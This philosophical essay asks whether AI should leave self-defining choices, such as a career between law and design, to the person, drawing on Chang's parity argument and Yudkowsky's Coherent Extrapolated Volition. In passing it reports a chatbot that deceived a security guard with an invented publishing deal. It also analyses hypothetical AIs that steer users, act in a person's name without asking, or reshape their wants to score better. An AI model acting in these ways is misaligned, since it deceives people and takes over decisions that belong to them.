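# Leaving Self-Defining Choices to the Person: A Design Principle for AI

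## Competing ideals of who to become, and the proposal to leave the choice to the person

A person deciding between a career in law and one in graphic design may admire both lives, know a good deal about each, and still not know which to choose. She is partly deciding what sort of person to be. An AI system that knows her well could make the decision for her or steer her toward one answer. One proposal in the philosophy and design of AI is that the system should do neither, and should leave a choice with the person when it helps settle which of several ideals she will live by. Here, "self-defining" describes such choices, though writers disagree about what exactly qualifies, and "deferral" means the AI's handing them back to the person.

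In *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter in the 2024 collection *AI Morality*, the philosopher Ruth Chang imagines a career app that tells its user what share of people with a similar psychological and cognitive profile have succeeded as lawyers and as graphic designers. We can extend her example with a user named Dana, who has spent one summer in a law office and another in a design studio. Dana has talked to people ten years into each career, and she holds both a place at a law school and an offer from the studio. The app puts her chances slightly higher in law. She has nothing obvious left to look up. She can picture herself as the advocate people come to in trouble or as a designer making things that strangers enjoy using, and whichever life she is picturing seems the one to have.

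### Ideals and temptations

Each of these is a self-ideal, a picture of the kind of person someone wants to be. The idea owes much to Strawson (1961), who observed in *Social Morality and Individual Ideal* that people form pictures of ideal forms of life, and that sharply opposed pictures can captivate the same person at different times, even from one hour to the next. The person's age, current reading and physical state all affect which picture appeals to them. His examples include devotion to duty, ascetic retreat, power and the cultivation of luxury.

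Strawson considered two replies. The first is that the pictures may be parts of one composite ideal in which each has its proper place. He thought this was true of a few exceptional people, but less common than we pretend. The second is that the variety may be mostly in the imagination, since people act much more consistently than they daydream, and an observer could rank a person's ideals by how far each one governs conduct. Strawson granted this, but warned that we easily exaggerate the unity of people we know in only one or two settings.

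He had human observers in mind, but his warning also applies fairly strongly to a machine whose information about Dana comes from her calendar and messages. She studied for months for the law entrance exam and draws only at weekends, but that may be because the exam had a fixed date and drawing has none. The machine might well conclude from this pattern that law is her dominant ideal.

A conflict between two self-ideals differs from a conflict between an ideal and a temptation. Suppose Dana had settled on design but kept putting off her portfolio to watch television. She would be in conflict, but she would already have taken a side. In *Conflicted Rational Animals*, Bruxvoort (2021) writes that a tempted person is not oscillating between two good options, and that giving in is normally easy and resisting is hard. A helper who knows Dana has chosen design can support that choice by blocking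 the television or nagging her about the deadline. If she is still torn between law and design, she has made no choice for a helper to support. A helper who reminds her every morning about law school and never mentions the studio is favoring one of her ideals over the other.

An option can be worse in some respect without being a temptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) opens with an example of a choice that isn't puzzling. A woman knowingly picks the more expensive of two options, perhaps a week in Paris over a week in Peoria, evidently because she thinks Paris is better overall. Dana can likewise take the lower-paid career without any failure of will. An AI that assumed she really wants the salary, and that drawing is a distraction, would mistake an ideal for a temptation. It could just as well mistake a temptation for an ideal, since law might attract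 her only because she is afraid of being poor. These cases can be hard to tell apart from outside.

### Extrapolating and assisting

Two kinds of AI could be involved in Dana's choice. An extrapolating AI infers what a person would want under better conditions, such as if they knew more, and acts on that. An assisting AI gives the person advice or acts when asked.

The standard illustration of extrapolation comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposes that a powerful AI act on the wishes humanity would share under such conditions. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him much, since he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky's improved conditions include being more the person one wished to be, as well as knowing more facts. This is a problem for Dana, because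 she wishes to be two different people. Yudkowsky recognized the problem, writing that uncertainty about what kind of person one would like to be may affect "hundreds or millions of other decisions".

He also listed ways someone might help Fred, and most of them have a counterpart in Dana's case. One can advise Fred or open the boxes and let him look. An assisting AI does this when it gives Dana the app's figures, arranges a day with a practising lawyer, or explains what the studio's contract commits her to. One can also hand Fred box B or destroy box A. Similarly, an extrapolating AI that had concluded in favour of law could accept the law-school place in Dana's name and turn down the studio without hearing from her. Or one can quietly move the diamond into the box Fred picked, as an extrapolating AI might wait for Dana to choose a career and then make it easier for her to pursue. So an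 extrapolating AI can leave the decision to her, even though it acts without instructions.

In practice, the two sorts are hard to separate. If Dana tells an assistant to "sort out my applications", it has to guess what she would want before it can act. *The Intercepted Self* (2025), which examines assistants that act on a user's behalf, suggests that the user should be able to recognise the assistant's actions as something they would or could have done themselves. That is a sensible test for booking a train, but the assistant cannot use it to decide which acceptance letter to send, because Dana could recognise either letter as hers. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, makes the general point that assistance normally serves a goal or life plan that the person already has, but many consequential decisions arise before the person has one.

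### Three strengths of the principle

Chang's account offers a reason to leave the choice to Dana even if a machine might guess well. The two careers may be on a par, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that a person in that position can commit to one option by putting her will behind it, which gives her a reason to choose it that she did not have before. Kozlovski applies this to AI in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (2023). He says it would be easy to write an algorithm that tells someone whether to become a musician or an accountant, but a person who obeys it gives up the power to shape who they are. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang compares the machine to well-meaning parents who choose a child's career, which may be a perfectly good one but still makes the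 child into the parents' version of herself.

Someone who thinks more knowledge would lead Dana to see one career as right will not be persuaded by this argument, and will regard leaving the choice to her as a refusal to help. Even people who accept the argument can draw quite different rules from it.

Under the strict rule, the AI never makes a self-defining choice for someone or recommends an option. It may give Dana the success rates, explain the bar exam and answer any other factual question, but it declines to say which career it would pick for her. Some technologists have called for a stricter rule that would limit machines to assisting people in every decision, from careers to hiring and bail. Chang thinks that rule is unenforceable and already broken, since algorithms have for years decided who qualifies for a mortgage. She proposes letting machines make choices for people but designing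 them to recognise hard choices and bring in a human.

A more permissive rule lets the AI inform, and recommend only if the person asks. Dana can ask "which would you choose for me?" and get an answer, but the AI may not act on it. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models with simulated users who asked the model to make an important life decision for them and said they would act on the reply. The models typically showed some hesitation, then recommended a course of action. Whether that reply is acceptable depends on how the rule is worded. The strict rule clearly forbids it, while the on-request rule may allow it because the user asked. However, a recommendation to someone who has said they will follow it is hard to distinguish from a decision.

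The third rule allows the AI to act provisionally as long as it keeps the other path open. It might accept a refundable place at the law school while asking the studio to hold its offer until spring. Yudkowsky similarly proposes that where humanity's course is not yet predictable, the AI should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". This rule permits the most action of the three, but it is also the only one that requires the AI to protect both of Dana's options. The strict rule would allow the AI to let the studio's offer lapse.

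Keeping a path open is harder than it sounds. Ji, drawing on the philosopher L. A. Paul, stresses that some experiences change what a person values, so nobody can fully assess them beforehand. After a year of law school, Dana may have a loan, new friends and a lawyer's way of thinking. The studio's offer may still stand, but she may no longer want it.

### Difficulties for any version

All three rules depend on someone being able to say which choices they cover. Kozlovski rejects high stakes as the test, since people already let algorithms trade stocks and drive cars, and he also rejects the line between personal and impersonal decisions. Chang's notion of a hard choice is too broad on its own, because by her account it can include choices between haircuts or toaster ovens. A criterion is also of limited use if the machine cannot apply it. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues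 that AI agents built to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify incommensurability, the condition he takes to make choices hard. Nor can the machine rely on the person to identify the choice, since Dana may ask only which deadline comes first and never mention that she is choosing who to be.

Leaving people to decide also has disadvantages for them. Dana loses time and sleep, and may lose one of the offers while she thinks. Ji observes that disadvantaged people tend to have fewer trusted guides and less room to experiment, and concludes that they suffer most when an AI misdirects them. That seems right, but for the same reasons, someone with no lawyer in the family and no careers adviser loses more than Dana does when an AI withholds a recommendation. Deferral also doesn't guarantee the benefit that is supposed to justify it. Chang acknowledges that people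 often drift, taking one of two options on a par without committing to it, because it is safe or will please their parents. "Law schools are populated with drifters", she writes. Dana may drift into law in the same way if an AI leaves the choice to her.

Even under the strict rule, an AI that leaves the choice to the person has plenty of room to steer it. Steering means influencing which option a person takes through the way the choice is presented, whether or not anyone intends it. The career app has to define "success", and if it counts income it will tend to favour law before Dana reads anything. Ji argues that AI can preserve the outward signs of a choice while a ranking or a score has already made one future look like the responsible one. He describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. A chatbot praised them for months, then claimed to have negotiated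 a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and sent him to meet an agent who did not exist. Most steering is not deceptive as this was, but the case shows how far a conversation can build up one picture of who a person might become. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on human–computer interaction, reports a related concern that AI involvement in identity-defining tasks can bypass the self-exploration through which people form a view of themselves.

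### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these questions comes in several kinds. Design texts such as Yudkowsky's record what a designer intended and what he left unsettled. Philosophical arguments bear on whether there is an answer for a machine to find. Researchers doing formal work study whether a machine could represent a choice like Dana's without forcing a ranking on it. Chang leads a project with this aim, which Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes. Psychologists have studied how people fare when they choose for themselves and when others choose for them, and experimenters can measure how far an assistant shifts a choice that it formally leaves open. There are also records of real use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a pattern in conversations in which the AI gave verdicts on career paths, dating and spending, while users asked its permission and adopted its judgments.

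None of the measurements could establish the principle alone. If a trial let an AI choose careers for half of a thousand people in Dana's position, and that half were more satisfied ten years later, the result would challenge anyone who favours self-choice because people know best what will satisfy them. It would not challenge anyone who favours it for Chang's reason, since a child can be content as the parents' version of herself. Measures of AI behaviour also start from a value judgment. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes people should not rely on present-day models for consequential decisions in a brief exchange. When 468 crowdworkers rated a sample of replies from across their tests, the typical rater agreed only weakly with the average of the others, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Even with more raters, a score from such a test could show how often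 a model defers, but not whether it should have deferred to Dana.

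## Design texts: what coherent extrapolated volition decides and what it leaves open

Yudkowsky wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* to describe what a powerful AI should aim at, assuming someone had already worked out how to give it a stable aim. He published it as a work in progress, predicting in the introduction that it would be out of date within weeks. In a note he added later, he admits that this took two days. He left the superseded passages in, so two rules that look equally firm may not be equally settled. This matters for Dana because much of what Yudkowsky wrote about leaving decisions to people is in the less settled parts.

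### Fred's two boxes

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, meaning what he wants once we allow for his mistake. Yudkowsky gives four reasons why box A would be no help. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it. He would look back and wish he had picked box B, which would have satisfied him. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and only guessed that this was box A. And he would have chosen box B if he had known one simple fact, which box held the diamond.

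All four explanations lead to the same box for Fred, which is why the example is so persuasive. They help much less with Dana. She isn't missing a simple fact, and she doesn't want law merely for the sake of something else. Looking back, she might be satisfied with either career, or spend years in either one wondering about the other. A helper could still try to predict which would make her happier, but the career app's slightly better odds of success in law don't measure that.

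One way to help Fred is to let him make his own mistake, so that he takes more care with boxes in future. This is the only reason in the example for leaving him alone, and it doesn't apply well to Dana, who probably won't choose a first career often enough to get good at it.

Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer and asks what code Fred would want for a beneficial AI. Fred would need years of teaching before he could answer, and he would have to settle moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Accidents along the way would affect his answer, and Yudkowsky expects that different possible histories of Fred would probably end in different AIs. Yet today's Fred wouldn't want a machine that filled the solar system with paperclips, even though he has never heard of either. Much of the proposal relies on the idea that a person's wishes can be clear about what to avoid but scattered about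 what to pursue.

### Spread, muddle and distance

An AI that extrapolates a person's volition needs to know how far to trust the result. Yudkowsky suggests three measures of this, which he calls ad hoc and expects to replace.

Spread is high when a volition is unpredictable or has several likely outcomes. For example, you might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on something random, something the AI doesn't know, or something that would take too much computing to work out. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to you as you are now. At short distance, you would agree as soon as you heard the explanation. At medium distance, the answer would seem obvious, but only after a long education. At long distance, you would find the volition incomprehensible.

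Suppose an AI modelled Dana's next twenty years many times over. If half the runs ended with a contented lawyer and half with a contented designer, her volition would have a lot of spread but no muddle. It would be badly muddled if the lawyers all wished they were designers and the designers wished the reverse. The distance would be short in both cases, because Dana can already picture each life and would recognise either as hers. Explaining one of them to her would therefore not settle the choice.

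Spread measures how well the AI can predict Dana's choice, not whether she has made it. Suppose she chose law in 95 of 100 runs because she tends to give in when her father calls. Her spread would be low, so an AI that waited only when the outcome was unpredictable would not wait for her, even if she were still struggling to decide. Spread can also be high for choices that nobody defines herself by, such as whether to eat a banana tomorrow. So an AI could not identify self-defining choices by spread alone.

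Distance affects how far one agent may go on another's behalf. Yudkowsky thinks a friend should help only as far as the other person would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's volition and have a strong urge to run each other's lives for the other person's own good. If Fred says he has heard his friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision.

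Yudkowsky does not apply the same rule to a machine. He imagines a genie that starts to explain why Fred's wish is dangerous and, when Fred angrily tells it to follow orders, grants the wish anyway. He sees little moral difference between killing Fred that way and shooting him. He says genies and humans need different precautions, presumably because a genie can do far more damage by obeying. That is reasonable for a lethal wish, but Dana's choice isn't lethal, and Yudkowsky gives no separate rule for someone who has heard the argument, disagrees and is in no danger.

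### The people we wished we were

Yudkowsky uses another story about Fred to explain the phrase "more the people we wished we were" in his formula. Fred decides to murder Steve and claims to be protecting other people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and that his claim is a rationalisation. It would also find that Fred thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, that he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate, and that this hope would deepen over the years. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, and rates this a medium-distance extrapolation.

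The story works because Fred has only one idea of who he would like to be, and it doesn't include hatred, which is more like a temptation for him than a rival ideal. Dana has two ideas of who she would like to be, and Yudkowsky saw that extrapolating such a person's wish to be better could increase her spread, because uncertainty about what kind of person to be affects so many other decisions.

He thought the clause could also make a person's choice more predictable. Someone who can't decide between living in Detroit and living in Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she were a nicer person. Dana's difficulty could go away in the same way if law attracted her only because she feared being poor and she would be glad to lose that fear. But if she lost the fear and still had both pictures of who she wants to be, the clause would make things worse. The AI is supposed to work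 toward the person she wishes she were, and it would reach a different person depending on which wish it began with.

Two other parts of the formula have the same problem. Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate people growing up together, not deciding everything alone in a padded cell. But the people Dana would grow up with depend on whether she spends her twenties among lawyers or designers. He also wants the AI to count only the desires a person would want counted. If Dana became a lawyer, she might dismiss her drawing as a hobby that got out of hand, while as a designer she might dismiss her pleasure in winning arguments. The AI would have to choose between these two possible Danas before it could use either one's opinion to filter her desires.

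Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopaedia-style account of the proposal, replaces the phrase about wished-for selves with better self-knowledge and, to some degree, better self-control. It adds that this raises further questions about which parts of the self should control which other parts, and those questions make up most of the problem in Dana's case.

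### Waiting, forbidding and refusing to guess

The rule most obviously relevant to her is to leave options open where humanity's course shows significant spread. Yudkowsky adds that the AI can work out the consequences either way while it waits.

He states this rule for humankind, so applying it to one person's ideals is an inference. It has some support, because he defines spread for a single person and, just before giving the rule, describes uncertainty about what kind of person to be as an individual's problem. But the AI he has in mind estimates the wishes of a population, which he thinks may be much easier to predict than any one member of it. The AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to some proposition without knowing how Dana would vote. He adds that most fine details about individuals may only add to the spread, or may never align with other people's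 wishes well enough to matter. Dana's career is presumably such a detail. The AI would probably leave her career alone because humanity has no shared wish about it, but that wouldn't oblige it to keep both of her offers open.

Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need less agreement among people's volitions to prevent something than to bring about one specific thing. As distance, spread and muddle grow, the AI's authority to push people toward something should weaken faster than its authority to stop them. In his example, there is an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. This may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping anyone who wants to destroy the cheesecakes we have.

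The asymmetry makes sense when there are thousands of things a society might do and a few that it must avoid. It protects a person much less when there are only two options. An AI that may not tell Dana to become a designer, but may rule out law, can still make her a designer. The two people she might become may also object with unequal force. Perhaps the designer would be appalled by a life of contract disputes, while the lawyer would only occasionally wonder whether she could still draw. An AI that looked for a "no" would find one in the designer and rule out law, even though it had learned only that one possible Dana has stronger feelings than the other.

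The young AI also must not guess. When spread and muddle make the extrapolation too chaotic, it leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything in the relevant sense, and he calls forcing a confident answer "a huge no-no". A version for Dana would have to ask Dana, since a programmer has no more right than the AI to pick her career.

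He does allow some searching before the AI gives up. It may extrapolate further or take the steps in a different order, provided that it has few alternatives to try, looks only for coherence and doesn't create coherence where none exists. A human judge would then check that the answer made sense. For one person's ideals, even this seems risky. If an AI tried two reasonable ways of extrapolating Dana's ideals and kept the one that produced a single career, its answer might depend more on the method than on her.

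These rules aren't equally firm. Yudkowsky demoted the one about yes and no in the same text, because he worried that rules requiring so much agreement would make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt. The open-options rule is firmer because it is part of the proposal's definition. But he also wants the AI to be able to rewrite or replace its own procedure if extrapolated humanity would want that, so even this rule is only a starting point.

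### Humankind in charge

One of Yudkowsky's stated aims is to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny, and he thinks at least some of the key decisions are rightfully ours. He describes the AI's rule as a breathing space in which humanity can grow up. He expects people's decisions to come to match their volitions as they grow wiser, and direct voting to take over gradually without a special provision.

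He would also prefer that the AI not argue with people or even show them its reasoning. He worries that humans who consulted it about morality would end up with no other way of answering moral questions. He writes that "we should invent our own philosophies". He guesses that people would want the AI to apply "emergency first aid" to civilization, without doing humanity's work or deciding its future. For that, the AI would need only a solution that was good enough across the range of things people might turn out to want.

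An AI that kept its reasoning to itself would suit humanity better than it would suit Dana. It could hardly talk her into law, but if the studio unexpectedly extended its deadline, she couldn't find out whether the AI had arranged it, or why. An assistant that explained itself would have more opportunity to persuade her, but she would also be more likely to notice it doing so.

The guarantee behind these hopes is weak. The suggestion from Yudkowsky that would protect Dana most directly is that the AI should choose a small set of universal background rules and not optimise every detail of individual lives. He compares these rules to laws of nature and wants people to be able to learn them all in a reasonable time. However, he deliberately leaves them out of the AI's starting procedure because they are guesses, add complexity, and matter only if humanity wants to live under such an AI. Such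 rules are also harder to remove later than to add. He relies on a decent starting procedure to produce them.

Yudkowsky refuses to write in a bill of rights for similar reasons. Christian Rovner, a questioner, worried that a majority of extrapolated volitions could coerce everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can't find an inalienable right recorded anywhere except in the people who perceive it, and that programmers who wrote their own list into the AI would be taking over the world. He expects humanity to adopt a bill of rights once the AI is running, but says that if he dared to write down ten rights himself, at least three would be wrong. He offers at most a "Last Judge", who might look at the predicted outcome before the AI starts and answer only yes or no. The judge could cancel the whole project but couldn't add specific protections, such as a clause about careers.

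An AI following coherent extrapolated volition could override even a decision that someone has already made. Yudkowsky says that your immediate decision counts for something in your extrapolated volition, but if your future self would predictably "shriek in horror" at it, your future self's judgment may override it. He has in mind moral progress, as when people came to recognise the accepted practice of slavery as a crime, but his wording doesn't limit the provision to crimes. If Dana chose law and the AI foresaw a future self who was a designer and was horrified by that choice, it could overrule her on behalf of someone she had not agreed to become.

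Some of this weakness comes from starting with humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky thought an AI that gave each person their own extrapolated wish might make sense as a final arrangement but not as a first one. A collective procedure can later hand control to individuals. Under an individual procedure, nobody could change the rules governing how individuals affect one another, so the programmers would have to get those rules permanently right on the first try. They would also have to settle who counts as an individual. A six-month-old infant may have no desire to become a human adult, and an AI that extrapolated the infant alone might turn it into something else. Yudkowsky adds that if control could pass from individuals to the collective but not back, he would advocate starting with individuals.

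This argument is serious, and like the reason for keeping both of Dana's offers open, it favours the starting point that rules out less. Its weakness is that individuals get control only if the majority decides to give it to them. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a selfish 80% might vote to disenfranchise everyone else, which could be just as hard to reverse. He also remarks that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Designing an AI to hand Dana's choice back to her is also a decision, because the designer takes a view about what matters in her life, even if not about which career she should have.

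### Later statements

Yudkowsky wrote in an online comment of August 2008 that an AI run on "an extrapolated human" should act only on the parts that cohere. The comment, quoted in the LessWrong forum's encyclopaedia entry on the proposal, denies that "coherent" means a person's extrapolated wishes always agree, as readers sometimes assume. Where extrapolation has several attractors, or places it could settle, the AI "should hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself". A satisficing avenue is one that is good enough, even if it is not the best.

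Yudkowsky is describing one human here, so the comment is closer to Dana's case than the 2004 open-options rule is. This makes the inference from humankind to a single person easier to defend than it would be from the earlier text alone. But the comment is only a few sentences long, and he doesn't say how long the AI should hold the avenues open, who bears the burden, or what happens when keeping one open means closing another.

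Arbital's weaker rule is that the AI should ignore areas where people's volitions fail to cohere. Such an AI would stop a machine from destroying everyone to make paperclips, but it wouldn't interfere with pizza toppings. It would leave Dana's career choice alone for the same reason, and give that choice no more protection than her choice of dinner. It could also let the studio's offer lapse, whereas an AI that had to keep her options open might need to phone the studio.

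The article also considers a person whose preferences conflict. She prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could give her whichever topping she would pick if she had to choose from all three. It could work out which one she would enjoy most. It could let her choose for herself and make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. Or it could predict what she would ask for after learning that her preferences are circular. If that prediction varied wildly with how the AI explained the circularity, the AI should go back to one of the other methods.

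The article doesn't rank the methods. That is fine for choosing a pizza, but for Dana the methods could lead to different lives, and only letting her choose would leave the decision with her. The advice about explanations is more useful because it gives an AI a practical reason to distrust its prediction of what Dana would want once she understood her situation. If one fair description of her situation leads her to law and another to design, the prediction partly reflects whoever wrote the description.

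An AI that tries to satisfy people can go wrong in another way when their wishes are still forming. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines an AI that follows the principle "Do what I want". It scores an outcome by how strongly the programmer wants a thing and how much of it exists. Twenty units of something he wants weakly score 20, and thirty units of something he wants strongly score 60. If the thing he weakly wants is hard to get, the AI does better by changing him to make him strongly want something plentiful, such as iron atoms. A ban on modifying him wouldn't work, because talking to him also modifies him.

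Influencing Dana would be harder to notice than turning a man into a lover of iron. She already wants two things, and an AI might need only a few encouraging remarks to strengthen one of them. If it scored itself on how well it satisfied her, it would have a reason to encourage whichever career was easier to arrange. Even if she ended up perfectly satisfied, that would not show that the AI had left the choice to her.

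Yudkowsky argues that the AI should aim to answer the question people are already asking when they ask what they should do, rather than pursue whatever they can be made to want. He thinks nobody can write that question out in full, but he includes "How can we get more control over our own lives?" among its parts. On this view, people value making their own choices, along with protecting their friends and having fun.

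### Help that leaves something to decide

Yudkowsky develops this idea in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He writes that being helped means another agent is pushing your future in roughly the direction you are pushing it yourself. A human helper can't foresee everything, so you always have something left to do. A much more intelligent helper might leave you nothing to do. Its help could be so strong that your choices no longer affected the result, or so reliable that you stopped trying.

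In his example, an AI predicts that you will earn $999,750 without help. Its goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250 and leaves. On one way of counting, you made 99.975% of the money yourself. But suppose the AI would have made up any shortfall it foresaw. Then you would have finished with exactly $1,000,000 even if you had worked less and earned less.

A different AI might give you a flat $1,000,000 whatever it expects you to earn. You finish with 1,000,000 + *e*, or $1,999,750 in this case, and each dollar you earn makes you a dollar richer. This AI gave you four thousand times as much money but constrained your future less.

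*Free to Optimize* presents this as a dispute between two views. One raises a good objection, that if the flat gift constrains you less, then your preferences depend on how the AI reached its decision as well as on what it did. The same $250 would be acceptable from an AI that had not worked out the final total, which makes it difficult for an AI to help you. The other view replies that people sometimes care how an outcome comes about as well as what it is. You wouldn't mind who cured cancer, but you might mind whether you had directed your own life. A reader's comment under the essay offers a neater version, in which what matters is what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard.

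Suppose an AI has concluded that Dana should be a lawyer and would step in if she leaned toward the studio. She leans toward law, so it does nothing. She was going to become a lawyer either way, yet a complete record of the AI's actions would look exactly like a record of real deferral. To tell the two apart, an inspector would have to find out what the AI would have done if she had leaned toward the studio.

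Yudkowsky's remedy resembles the background rules he described in 2004. People learn how gravity works and design aeroplanes around it, rather than praying to it, because they understand that it doesn't adjust to their needs. An AI could likewise give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to use in planning their own lives. In 2004 he treated such rules as a guess about what would make a nice place to live, but by 2009 he was offering them as a minimum that any other solution should at least match. It is harder to see how this would work for an assistant that Dana talks to every day, since much of its usefulness comes from adjusting to her.

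### A built-in rule or an extrapolated wish

In these later essays, Yudkowsky treats authorship, meaning a person shaping her own life through her own choices, as something people want. If an AI extrapolates their volition correctly, it will find this wish and respect it. A designer could instead make respecting authorship a rule that the AI must follow regardless of what its extrapolation concludes.

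Relying on the wish keeps the programmers from imposing their own philosophy and lets the AI accommodate someone who would prefer to be told what to do. Most people probably want some control over their lives, so humanity's volitions may well cohere on this point. But the protection depends on how accurate the extrapolation is. If the AI misjudges how much Dana cares about choosing for herself, there is no second safeguard.

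A more basic problem is that a person may not have settled whether she wants to make her own decisions. She might be torn between an ideal of independence and the ideal of giving up her own decisions by joining a religious order and vowing obedience. To work out whether she would want to decide for herself if she were more the person she wished to be, an AI would first need to know which ideal she would settle on. A built-in rule that leaves the choice to her would let her decide without requiring the AI to know this.

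For choices between self-ideals, then, the built-in rule seems the better starting point, perhaps with the person allowed to waive it. Yudkowsky's argument against a bill of rights still counts against the rule, because someone would have to define in advance which choices it covered, and that definition could easily be one of the three in ten that he expected to get wrong.

Nobody has built an AI that does any of this. Yudkowsky wrote that he was describing what he wanted, not how to achieve it, and that the chances of writing such a system with ordinary programming were "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". He also said he might scrap the idea in 2005. According to Arbital, coherent extrapolated volition isn't a suitable goal for a project's first advanced AI, which should carry out limited tasks instead.

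The texts are good evidence of what Yudkowsky proposed. He did not think extrapolation had to produce a single answer, and he wanted the AI to wait when it didn't. The texts cannot show that a machine could measure the spread in a real person's future, or that it would keep waiting once it could predict her. They also don't establish whether Dana would still be torn if she knew everything the AI knew, a question Yudkowsky left to the extrapolation.

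## Philosophical argument: whether better information could settle a choice between ideals

Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes some choices hard, which is a version of the question Yudkowsky left open, but without AI. If these choices are hard only because people know too little, a well-informed machine could in principle finish Dana's deliberation for her. Chang thinks ignorance is the wrong explanation, and her argument begins with an example about dessert.

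### Sorbet and pie

In *Hard Choices*, Chang describes a diner who tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and considers only which tastes better to her right now. Chang picks this question because the diner is the authority on the answer, within a small margin of error. The diner compares the tart, cold sorbet with the sweet, warm pie and judges that neither tastes better. To check whether they taste equally good, she adds whipped cream to the pie. This improves the pie, but she still doesn't find it better than the sorbet. If the two had been exactly equal, the cream would have put the pie ahead.

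The full argument for parity runs as follows:

1. The pie is neither better nor worse than the sorbet in taste.
2. The pie with cream is better than the plain pie.
3. The pie with cream is not better than the sorbet.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally good, anything better than the pie would also be better than the sorbet. The pie with cream is a counterexample, so they are not equally good.
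5. So the pie is not better than the sorbet, not worse, and not equally good.
6. The two are still comparable in taste.
7. So they stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls parity.

Chang calls the first five steps the Small Improvement Argument, and she defends the sixth separately. Every step has to concern the same quality, in this case taste. Putting a $20 bill under the plate wouldn't support the argument, because it would make the pie more attractive but no tastier.

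Dana can apply the test to her two careers. Suppose the studio raises its salary offer by $500. If the careers had been exactly equal, this improvement should end her indecision, but it almost certainly wouldn't. Chang cites a 2016 paper by Messerli and Reuter as evidence that people do judge this way, though a judgment many people share can still be mistaken.

### Three explanations Chang rejects

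Chang accepts that people facing hard choices are usually ignorant of a great deal, but she denies that this makes the choices hard, because the diner has all the information she needs and still can't rank the desserts. She says the same of some weightier questions, such as whether a week of severe pain is worse than a year of moderate headaches. That example supports her claim less well, because a patient who hasn't had a year of headaches may misjudge how bad it would be.

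On questions where nobody has this kind of authority, Chang thinks we need only practical certainty, which is enough confidence for what is at stake. You can be sure enough that you turned off the kitchen lights to carry on to work, but you would want to be much surer that you hadn't left your baby in a parked car. She argues that people can be practically certain that neither of two options is better and that the two aren't equal. But she says this gets harder as the stakes rise, and Dana's stakes are high. Chang extends her argument from desserts to careers by suggesting that what explains the easy cases may explain the others too. It may, but Dana can't rule out that another summer in the law office would show her she hates conflict.

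The second explanation is incommensurability, which Chang defines narrowly as the lack of a common unit for measuring two values. Nobody can say, for example, that the intellectual satisfaction of one career is 1.18 times the financial security of another. But a choice can be easy without a common unit. No unit measures a slice of pie against a lifetime's achievement, yet everyone knows which adds more to a life.

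Incomparability is harder to dismiss, because someone who thinks Dana's careers can't be compared will accept the first five steps. Chang objects that people respond to hard choices by reasoning. When one option is better, a rational person chooses it, and when two are equal, she can pick either. When two options are incomparable, she has no rational basis for choosing and can only "plump" for one. Sartre thought one of his students was in that position when choosing between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. But people who agonise over careers often conclude, apparently rationally, that they have most reason to take one of them.

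Joseph Raz, who believes some options are incomparable, replies that even if a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear can make it rational to take it. Chang answers that Raz counts the want twice if it was already part of the original comparison, and changes the question if it wasn't.

Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, also offers what she calls the chaining argument. It starts with a design job so bad that law is clearly better, then improves the job in small steps until it becomes the one the studio is offering Dana. The first job is comparable with law, and it is hard to believe that any one small improvement could make the next job incomparable with law. So the studio's job must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this resembles the old puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet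 removing enough of them leaves no heap. If "comparable with" is vague in the way "heap" is, the chaining argument proves nothing. Chang had argued that it isn't vague, but Elson finds her defence unconvincing. His objection seems strong enough that the sixth step has to rest mainly on Chang's claim about how people reason.

### What parity would mean for Dana

Parity sounds paradoxical if we think of value as a weight, since one side of a scale must be heavier or the two must balance. Chang replies that weights differ only in quantity, whereas pleasures and careers also differ in quality. She describes the difference between two options by its size and its direction. The difference has both if one option is better, neither if they are equal, and size but no direction if they are on a par. Parity can happen when two things are very unlike each other but in the same neighbourhood of value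 overall. A teacher might give a B both to an original essay that is badly developed and to a solid essay that repeats what the class covered, without thinking either one better.

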